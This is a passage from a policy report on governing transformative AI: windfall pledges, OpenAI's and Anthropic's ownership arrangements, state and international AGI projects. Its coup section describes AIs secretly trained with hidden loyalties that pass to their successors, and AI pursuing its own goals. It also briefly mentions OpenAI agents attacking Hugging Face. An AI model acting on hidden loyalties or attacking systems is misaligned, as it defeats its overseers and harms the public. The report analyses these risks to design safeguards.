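If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 without a clause, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If both companies pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, so that d is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28, the leader raises its safety level to 0.72, and the chance of disaster drops to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it has pledged half its winnings, because disaster is much less likely. The other company's expected payoff rises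 from 0.20 to 0.47.

Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from signing a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions. In their standard case of two companies that do not yet know who is ahead, both gain from pledging the whole prize if they consider donating it at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. More competitors, closer competition and greater enmity strengthen the case for joining. Companies that later learn who is ahead usually still prefer to have the clause, though the leader would like to renegotiate a smaller pledge.

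These results support a much larger pledge than the one in the 2020 schedule. In the worked example, a pledge of 16%, the rate for a company earning 5% of gross world product, would raise safety only from 0.40 to 0.46. Making the leader fully safe would take a pledge of about 65%.

In the model, a company that is far ahead also has the least reason to sign a clause. If its lead is at least as large as its enmity, it can already choose full safety, and a clause only costs it money. An organization with a decisive lead would therefore be the one with a reason to back out, so signing early helps only if somebody can still enforce the contract later.

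Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only when every competitor has joined, which avoids putting signatories at a disadvantage but lets a single company block it. They also assume that companies know how dangerous the race is. Executives who think the risk of disaster is tiny would see little reason to give up half the prize to reduce it.

### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it limited what investors could earn, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Unlike the windfall clause, the cap applied to each investor's return and gave away everything above the limit rather than a percentage.

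The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company's stock. To see what this changed, suppose investors put $10 billion into a simplified company, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and only they and the nonprofit have a claim on the proceeds.

| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
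|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with stock as long as the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. The real figures depend on caps that could differ between investors and on the Foundation's warrant for more shares, though the warrant would have to be enormous to change the pattern. OpenAI gave up the nonprofit's claim to nearly everything in the most extreme outcomes in return for about a quarter in every outcome.

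Trading the cap for stock was reasonable as an ordinary investment, because the nonprofit now has a valuable stake even if OpenAI never becomes more than a very successful software company. But it was a bad way to prepare for transformative AI, since that is the scenario the cap was designed for and where it mattered most. Not For Private Gain adds that the cap limited how much influence investors would have if OpenAI grew exceptionally powerful.

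OpenAI's profit cap lasted only about six years, even though it was part of a legal structure. The board agreed to remove it without a vote by the people it was supposed to benefit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead.

### The Foundation's wealth and its grants

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, for a total of about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the equity stake at close to $200 billion.

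In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. This comparison is a little harsh, because the Foundation received its stock only in late October and can't spend shares in an unlisted company without finding a buyer. The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence about its generosity, but they do show that the Foundation can hold a large stake while distributing little money.

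To give on a scale that matches its wealth, the Foundation would have to sell stock or receive large dividends. Any sale would reduce its claim on a future windfall, and selling too quickly could also lower the price of its remaining stock. Directors who expect OpenAI to become far more valuable can always justify waiting another year. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and it suits the company if the Foundation rarely sells.

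### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own pledge on 18 October 2026, about a month before its stock market listing closed. The plan, set out in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), needed stockholders' approval. It would start the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares and allow the board to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

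The wording allows two very different results. Suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable as the baseline and the board adds shares at every opportunity.

If each step is 50% of the original baseline, a rise of 900% contains 18 steps. The fund would own

5% + (18 × 2%) = 41%

of the company. If each step is a 50% rise on the step before, the value has to multiply by 1.5 each time. Five steps bring it to about 7.6 times the baseline and six would bring it to 11.4, so the company has completed only five. The fund would then own

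5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%

For a company that grew from $1.5 trillion to $15 trillion, the two readings differ by $3.9 trillion. The second is more plausible, because the first would entitle the fund to 101% of the company once its value had risen 25-fold. Under the second, the fund would be entitled to only 27% even after a hundredfold rise.

Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the share sale and Google 13.4%, not counting some additional shares. A tenfold rise would therefore make the fund about as large an owner as Amazon is now if the board cooperated, which it would not have to do. At a value of $15 trillion, each 2% would be worth $300 billion, and stockholders would have a strong reason to argue that the company needed the money for computers.

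The fund's legal form makes the pledge easier to reverse. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, and the owner of such a company can normally change its rules or close it unless a contract or certificate forbids it. A charity would have answered to a state attorney general. Anthropic chose a company because it wants to be able to switch between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations", for example workers who lose out to AI. None of the shares may go toward lobbying or political donations.

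When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not disclosed who would oversee it or who would receive its money (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and could choose directors who would protect the fund. That protection would fail if the founders and employees both wanted the shares back and Mowshowitz is right that together they can overrule the trust.

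### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their stakes. Fortune (2026) describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth, which is nearly the same while most of that wealth is Anthropic stock. Together they own about 1.7 billion shares, so the pledge was worth roughly $112 billion at the offer price, somewhat more than the fund's initial 5%. According to EconoTimes, the company says the fund and earlier pledges together amount to about 20% of its shares.

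Whether a personal pledge can be enforced depends on its legal terms. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a public but nonbinding promise by billionaires, with the Founders Pledge, which legally binds entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their companies. If the Anthropic pledge is nonbinding, a founder could drop it after a divorce, a quarrel or a change of heart, and nobody could sue to enforce it.

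Keeping the pledge would greatly reduce the founders' wealth but not their power, because they control the company through the Class F share.

### Who can cancel, and who benefits abroad

| Pledge | Who can cancel or weaken it | People outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (proposed) | The company and distributor, if they agree to amend the contract; a dominant company might refuse to pay | Worldwide distribution is the starting assumption |
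| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI, which removed it in 2025 after review by two attorneys general | Possible beneficiaries of the nonprofit's mission |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation's board can sell it, but must spend the money on its charitable purpose | Included in the mission, with no publicly known minimum share |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Probably Anthropic's board, unless an undisclosed rule prevents it | Possible, but recipients were undisclosed in October 2026 |
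| Anthropic founders' pledge | Each founder, unless legally bound | Up to each founder |

The Foundation's stake is the most secure of the pledges now in force, because charity law ties the money to a purpose and lets a public official enforce it. But that purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to justify a malaria programme in Nigeria or a research institute in San Francisco. A board can honour it for decades without sending a fixed share of the money anywhere.

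A company would find a tax harder to cancel than a pledge, and O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the windfall clause, though they do not expect governments to agree on one soon. A national tax would mostly benefit the country that collected it, which for the leading laboratories is usually the United States. An American who loses a job to AI can vote for politicians who promise to tax OpenAI and Anthropic, but a call-centre worker in Manila cannot, and would depend on what a few directors and founders in San Francisco choose to give.

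## A project run or controlled by one state

A government that does not want a few founders and directors to control transformative AI could take control itself. The most direct way is to set up a state laboratory, where researchers work for the government and take orders from officials. A government could also merge the leading companies into one project under its direction. That would keep their teams and computers together, but the government would have to compensate shareholders and find roles for several chief executives. Or it could leave the companies in private hands and steer them through contracts, licences and threats.

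Companies under heavy state control keep their boards, trusts and charters, but officials overrule them at will. Outsiders may then find it hard to tell who made a decision. Anthropic's staff switched off two models in June 2026, but a government order had left them little choice.

### The Manhattan Project and its imitators

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, mixed these forms. The US Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, but the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory and the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford. The project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak.

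Few elected politicians knew about the Manhattan Project. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman received his first full briefing almost two weeks after he became president. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition urging him not to use the bomb before Japan had seen and refused detailed surrender terms, but the petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress set permanent rules for atomic energy only in 1946, a year after the bomb was first used, when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

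American advocates of a national AGI project often invoke this history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would give them a role closer to DuPont's than to a state laboratory's.

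Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would act against such a project. The Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, but satellites can detect large data centres, and a country that feared losing the race could sabotage them.

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models to speed up scientific discovery. The following month, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. The mission gives the state a large scientific programme built partly on private models, but no authority over the companies that make them.

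### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has tried to exert that kind of authority as a customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

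Talks failed in early 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Trump banned its products across the government. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and blocked both bans. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The government may reject a supplier's terms, but it may not use its other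 powers to punish the supplier for them.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

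The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight a war. But Anthropic estimates that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and few companies could afford to lose that much defending a principle. The government also had another supplier ready. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract that OpenAI signed. A state laboratory would have no contract to argue about, and only the staff or the AI itself could refuse.

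### Government shareholders and inspectors

Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and that Anthropic was staying out. By then, OpenAI had spent more than a year discussing a "Public Wealth Fund" with White House officials, to which it would donate 1% to 5% of its stock, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July, Altman suggested that every leading AI company give 5% to American sovereign funds, as Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The talks were still at an early stage, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

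At a valuation of $1 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. If a company earned $5 trillion a year and paid out all of it, a 5% stake would bring each American a little over $700 a year. The illustrative windfall clause would give each of them about $2,400 if it paid only Americans.

The stake would bring the government little formal power. The government could not appoint any of OpenAI's directors, because only the OpenAI Foundation can do that. But the stake would give officials a reason to regulate the company leniently. If blocking a dangerous model cut the share price by a fifth, the government would lose $10 billion on its investment. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the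 companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable.

The government would learn more useful information from inspectors than from owning shares. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Evaluators at OpenAI might have recognized the warning signs in the two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But if the evaluators reported only to the executive branch, the president would learn about a powerful new system before Congress or the courts did.

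### China's companies and the Communist Party

China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the state has several ways to direct these companies. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. A 2017 law requires all organizations to support the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party also has committees inside most large companies.

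The government can also gain influence through very small stakes. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received the right to appoint one of its three directors. That right gave the state more say over the business than an ordinary 5% stake in OpenAI would give the US government.

Much less is known about what would happen if a Chinese company approached AGI. The Communist Party could leave the company in place under closer supervision, or merge several laboratories under a ministry or the army. It has published no rules for choosing between these options or deciding who would command the system. The company's charter would probably matter little, because its directors could not expect a court to protect them from the party's leaders.

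### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging the AGI work of the United States and its allies would probably do more harm than good, but argues that nobody should be confident either way.

The best argument for merging is that Western laboratories would no longer have to cut corners to beat one another. Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances of a disaster. If each of five projects had an independent 10% chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance that at least one would do so is

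1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or 41%. A single project with the same 10% chance would be much safer. But projects that share methods tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the 41% down, and a single project under pressure to beat China might take more risks than any of the five. Competing companies also have some reason to inspect one another's models and publish safety research, and regulators could restrain them without a merger.

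The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could combine the West's computers and move faster, and a larger lead would give it more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China would probably respond by merging its own laboratories. For example, the mergers might cut the time to AGI from 24 months to 20 in the United States and from 30 months to 25 in China. The American lead would then shrink from six months to five, and both countries would have less time to prepare. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project, and a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause.

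A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help with security, but it would also attract more determined spies. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop criminals and smaller states from obtaining stolen models than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to attack even a well-defended target. The government could instead demand high security from several companies, though how many it could protect against the best-equipped attackers is uncertain.

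Forethought decides against merging mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to understand its work and expose misconduct. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best system, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project's leaders would work closely with the president, and neither would be much of a check on the other.

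Careful design could reduce these dangers. The project's rules might limit it to training and testing the basic models, and require it to share nearly the best of them with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. However, a state monopoly would share its models only while its policy required it, because unlike a company, it would not lose customers by withholding them. Forethought had not seen a plan that would stop such a project from ignoring its own rules once it was powerful.

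These arguments are convincing about power but much weaker about safety, because Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who put it at 50% could reasonably accept more concentration of power for even a modest improvement in safety.

Rising costs will probably reduce the number of laboratories, but a merger is not inevitable. If AGI brings in more than twice its development cost, two projects can split the income and both profit. Governments can also meet most of their security needs through contracts, as they do with makers of fighter jets.

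### Seizing power without soldiers

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The constitution gave the Assembly the right to hold that vote, but lawmakers were able to hold it only because soldiers hesitated.

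Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from coup leaders needing other people's cooperation. If AI systems can fly the drones, run the ministries and read the intercepted messages, whoever commands those systems needs hardly anyone else to help, or even to stand aside.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, perhaps gradually and in the name of efficiency, with AI that openly obeys only him. A developer could secretly train an AI to serve him, and the AI could pass on that loyalty when it helps build its successors. If the army installed those successors, the developer could then use them against it. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons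 design to outwit everyone else.

A single national project makes all three easier. It has the closest links to the army, the fewest outside experts able to detect a hidden loyalty, and the least need to share its best system. A project director with the passwords could act against the president who appointed him, so the plotters would not have to be politicians.

Armies still depend on people, and generals have good reasons not to hand their jobs to a machine that obeys only the president. A robot army loyal to one man would therefore take years to build, giving others time to object. The danger grows if officials think an enemy is automating faster, since objecting would then look like weakness. A plotter would also have to trust the AI completely, because using it for a coup would mean removing the other people who could restrain it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then pursue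 them much more easily.

### Rules against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules for developers and governments that would suit the founding charter of a national project.

The charter's most important rule is that the AI obeys the law and refuses to help anyone, including the president and the head of the project, seize power illegally. This rule is simple to apply when an order is plainly illegal, such as an order to arrest members of a legislature to prevent a vote. But in most real crises, a president's lawyers will have written a memo explaining why the order is lawful. A court might need months to decide, but the AI would have to act within minutes. Until judges had ruled, the AI could refuse any order that would stop a court, legislature or election from functioning, though an enemy might exploit the delay.

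The dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly a defence ministry may resist such a rule. Hegseth objected to limits that a private company had chosen, and could accept limits that Congress had written into law. But to a commander, an AI that refuses an unlawful order during an operation is also an AI that might shut down unexpectedly.

The rules would also require several overseers, say three of five, to approve the AI's most dangerous uses and any changes to its instructions. If Congress, the courts and the president each choose some of the overseers, a plotter has to win over people with different loyalties. The vote would add no protection if the president could appoint and dismiss three of the five.

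Records of how people use the AI would help investigators discover a plot, provided that someone outside the project keeps them so that staff can't delete the evidence. There would be far too many records for people to read, so the overseers would need their own AI to search them, preferably one from a different developer. The same reasoning supports buying military AI from several companies, so that one model with a hidden loyalty would control only part of the army.

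Every branch of government also needs access to the project's AI, because a congressional committee cannot properly question a project whose staff have far cleverer AI advisers than its own. An older version may not be enough. If AI makes research ten times faster, a six-month-old model is behind by what used to be five years of progress. But each additional group with access could leak, so the project's security officers would probably oppose a rule granting access to every branch more than any of the other rules.

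### Whether a constitution is enough

A national project would begin with rules that no company has. In the United States, the Constitution and ordinary law already give some answer to each of the five questions:

| Question | Existing answer | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | The president nominates senior officials, the Senate confirms them, and the president can usually dismiss them | The president gives the real authority to an adviser who needs no confirmation |
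| Who can halt a system? | The president, Congress by passing a law or refusing money, and the courts | Congress and the courts do not know what the project is doing |
| Who receives the proceeds? | The Treasury, and only Congress can authorize spending | The AI supplies what the project needs, so it can manage without money from Congress |
| Who can change the rules? | Congress can change laws, and the president can change executive orders | Staff secretly change the AI's instructions |
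| Who can enforce them? | Courts, Congress and voters | Officials or AI systems ignore a court order |

Congress's power over money is probably the strongest of these checks. Congress can end a project's funding by not passing a new budget for it, whereas stopping the project by law may require overriding a veto, which a president with 34 loyal senators out of 100 can prevent. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time because the framers feared a permanent army under one man's command. A charter for a national AGI project could copy that limit and apply it to computing power and electricity as well as money, since an AI that can earn its own income may not need money from Congress.

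The Manhattan Project operated under the US Constitution, but secrecy left most of Congress unable to use its powers. Written limits on leaders can also disappear quickly. In 2018 China's National People's Congress voted 2,958 to two to abolish the presidency's two-term limit. American amendments are much harder to pass, since they need the approval of three-quarters of the states, but a president with an obedient AI might ignore constitutional limits instead of amending them.

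A constitution therefore defines well who should decide, but it relies on thousands of people to refuse orders from anyone else. As AI takes over those people's work, a national project would need extra rules to replace the check they provide, and Congress would have to write those rules before the project became powerful enough to ignore Congress.

Even a project that obeyed the U.S. Constitution perfectly would answer to the voters of one country, which has about 4% of the world's population. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only people in the United States, and constitutional protection against unreasonable searches generally does not extend to foreigners abroad, so an American AI could legally monitor them.

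## An international project modelled on Intelsat or CERN

Several governments could own an AGI project together instead of leaving AGI to one state. A treaty would fix what each government pays, how many votes it has and what it gets back. In 1964 the United States and a group of allies did this for satellite communications, another expensive technology with both commercial and military uses, when they set up the satellite network Intelsat.

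### Intelsat's temporary treaty

The United States could have built the Intelsat network alone. It led the world in communications satellites, as MacAskill and Hadshar recount in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It chose an international network because it wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly network serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board, to set up a global system with other countries.

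Two years later the partners signed a temporary treaty, which Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints. Each member paid a percentage of the costs, owned the same percentage of the satellites and had the same percentage of the votes. This is weighted voting, and the weights came from each country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%. New members could take up to 17% between them, and every original share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than

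0.83 × 61% = 50.6%

The United States could win any ordinary vote on its own. For 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed the support of partners with another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days over a budget, a contract or a launch, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, and the support of those three was enough. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

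COMSAT managed the system and bought the satellites from other companies. Members could use the resulting inventions in the network without paying royalties, but the treaty excluded inventions related to rockets, which could also carry nuclear weapons.

### The permanent agreement

The promise of new terms had helped persuade the other governments to join. The temporary treaty required a report on permanent rules by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The new rules were meant to be in force by 1970 but took effect only in 1973. The temporary treaty stayed in force until then, so delay favoured the United States.

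The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature seven years after the temporary treaty. It capped the United States at 40% of the votes, regardless of how much it used the system. It also created an assembly where each country had one vote, and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. The agreement made it easier for members to build separate regional networks, which the temporary terms had ruled out.

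Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing but about two years after the treaty's target date. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Then customers began moving to domestic satellites, regional networks and fibre-optic cables. Intelsat was not allowed to charge rich countries less than poor ones, so competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices everywhere. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support it, and its members privatized it in 2001.

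### What the precedent supports

MacAskill and Hadshar infer that a leading state may choose to share control of an important technology, and that weighted voting can give its allies some influence while it keeps the largest say. They credit the small group of negotiators and the temporary terms for the speed of the agreement, which was reached only two years after the American law of 1962. They also think a joint project can steer how a technology develops. AT&T preferred a satellite design that was closer to ready, but Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which worked with cheaper ground stations and so suited poor countries.

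A single success shows that such a project is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Forethought does not claim that an international AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

The largest difference may be whether the lead is expected to shrink or grow. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up later influence in return for control of the early decisions. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow has much less reason to promise to renegotiate. But the United States depends on its allies more than it did then. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that nobody else can currently supply, whereas for satellites the United States mainly needed foreign ground stations and agreement on radio frequencies.

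### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out a detailed plan based on the precedent, including a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base" and published them so that others could find the faults.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chipmaking depends on their companies. The founders and later investors would own the project in fixed proportions:

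| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15% together | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked members, for example by hacking them. Votes depend on ownership rather than population because a country with AGI might increase its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens, as Forethought argues in its note on world government. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could take over.

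The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. It would own the resulting models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and would have to accept inspections to check that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

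The project would need to revise that limit often. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a country could build it without coming near the limit. The draft lets the project change the limit, but lowering it would bring many more laboratories under inspection.

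### Two votes

Most decisions under MacAskill's plan would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could double the budget for the next training run even if every other owner objected. Under Intelsat's temporary treaty, it needed partners' support to approve a budget, even with 61% of the votes. The plan would give it a smaller share but more freedom over spending, within a safety policy approved by owners with two-thirds of the votes.

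Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and MacAskill's proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include deploying a model, publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), choosing the company that builds it, limiting the goals developers may give the model, and amending the treaty.

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model, and that the other eight founders hold equal shares of 1.875%. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan support it. That makes six founders, but their votes come to only

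52% + (5 × 1.875%) = 61.4%

The United States still needs about 5.3 percentage points. It can get them from the remaining three founders, which would bring the total to 67%, or from countries that invested later.

This calculation counts all the shares. If only shares that somebody can vote count, the result is very different. The 23% set aside for later investors has no votes until somebody buys it, and never has any if companies do. Without that 23%, the American share becomes

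52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

which is more than two-thirds. The United States would still need five other founders under MacAskill's proposal. But his draft treaty leaves out the founders' test, so on this count the United States could deploy the model, or amend the treaty, without a single partner. The drafters could fix this by adding the test or counting all the shares.

The United States would also have a veto over every major decision, because its partners together would hold at most 48% of the vote. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the partners could not penalize the United States for breaking it without its consent. Intelsat's members, by contrast, agreed to set up an impartial tribunal for their legal disputes.

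### Keys and switches

MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

The project would also encrypt the models and divide the key among the founders, so that any six of them, but no fewer, could open a model. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives a different point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Requiring six people works in a similar way, but with a more complicated curve.

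These protections are stronger than the votes, but they have gaps. A model normally has to be unlocked to run, so unless the chips kept it protected, American officials could try to copy it from a working data centre on their own territory, and a later shutdown would not help. If any one founder can use the switches, a hostile government could also stop the whole project by bribing or hacking a single founder. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the switches, and he offers a weaker alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

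### What countries outside the project would receive

Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, trade in products made with it, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the ownership, half divided equally between countries and half by population. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

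If the project earned $5 trillion in a year and paid out all of it, each half of the 10% share would be $250 billion. With 190 countries in good standing and eight billion people, each country would receive $1.3 billion plus about $31 per person. India would get roughly $32 per person, while Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would get more than $130,000 per person. Dividing the whole 10% by population would give everyone about $62, but small countries would then have little reason to sign.

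### Keeping the arrangement temporary

As with Intelsat, the first treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. MacAskill counts an AI as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

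The draft has no rule for what happens if the members fail to agree. The American veto would probably keep the old terms in force, as delay did at Intelsat. Five years could also be too long, because the project might become a de facto world government before negotiations ended. A better clause would automatically reduce the American share, say to 40%, if the members missed the deadline.

### The CERN model

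CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the other common model. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits it to pure science and closely related research, bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Richer members pay more, but each country has one vote. Members must agree unanimously to admit a new state under the ordinary procedure, and every member must accept an amendment. The director and staff may not take instructions from any government.

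These rules suit research that has no immediate buyers and no obvious military use, but AGI would have both. It would also be hard to persuade the United States to accept equal votes. If MacAskill's nine founders paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the United States would pay roughly 60% of the bill but have only a ninth of the votes.

Recent plans for a "CERN for AI" depart from many of CERN's rules. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would work with companies, earn money from licences and do its sensitive research in-house. Member countries would have final control, advised by two independent expert boards, and countries outside the EU could join at different levels of access. The budget is small compared with Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion, so the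 institution would be more likely to produce useful safety research than to reach AGI first.

### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. MAGIC would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set size. The paper suggests 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Cloud computing companies would enforce the ban, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

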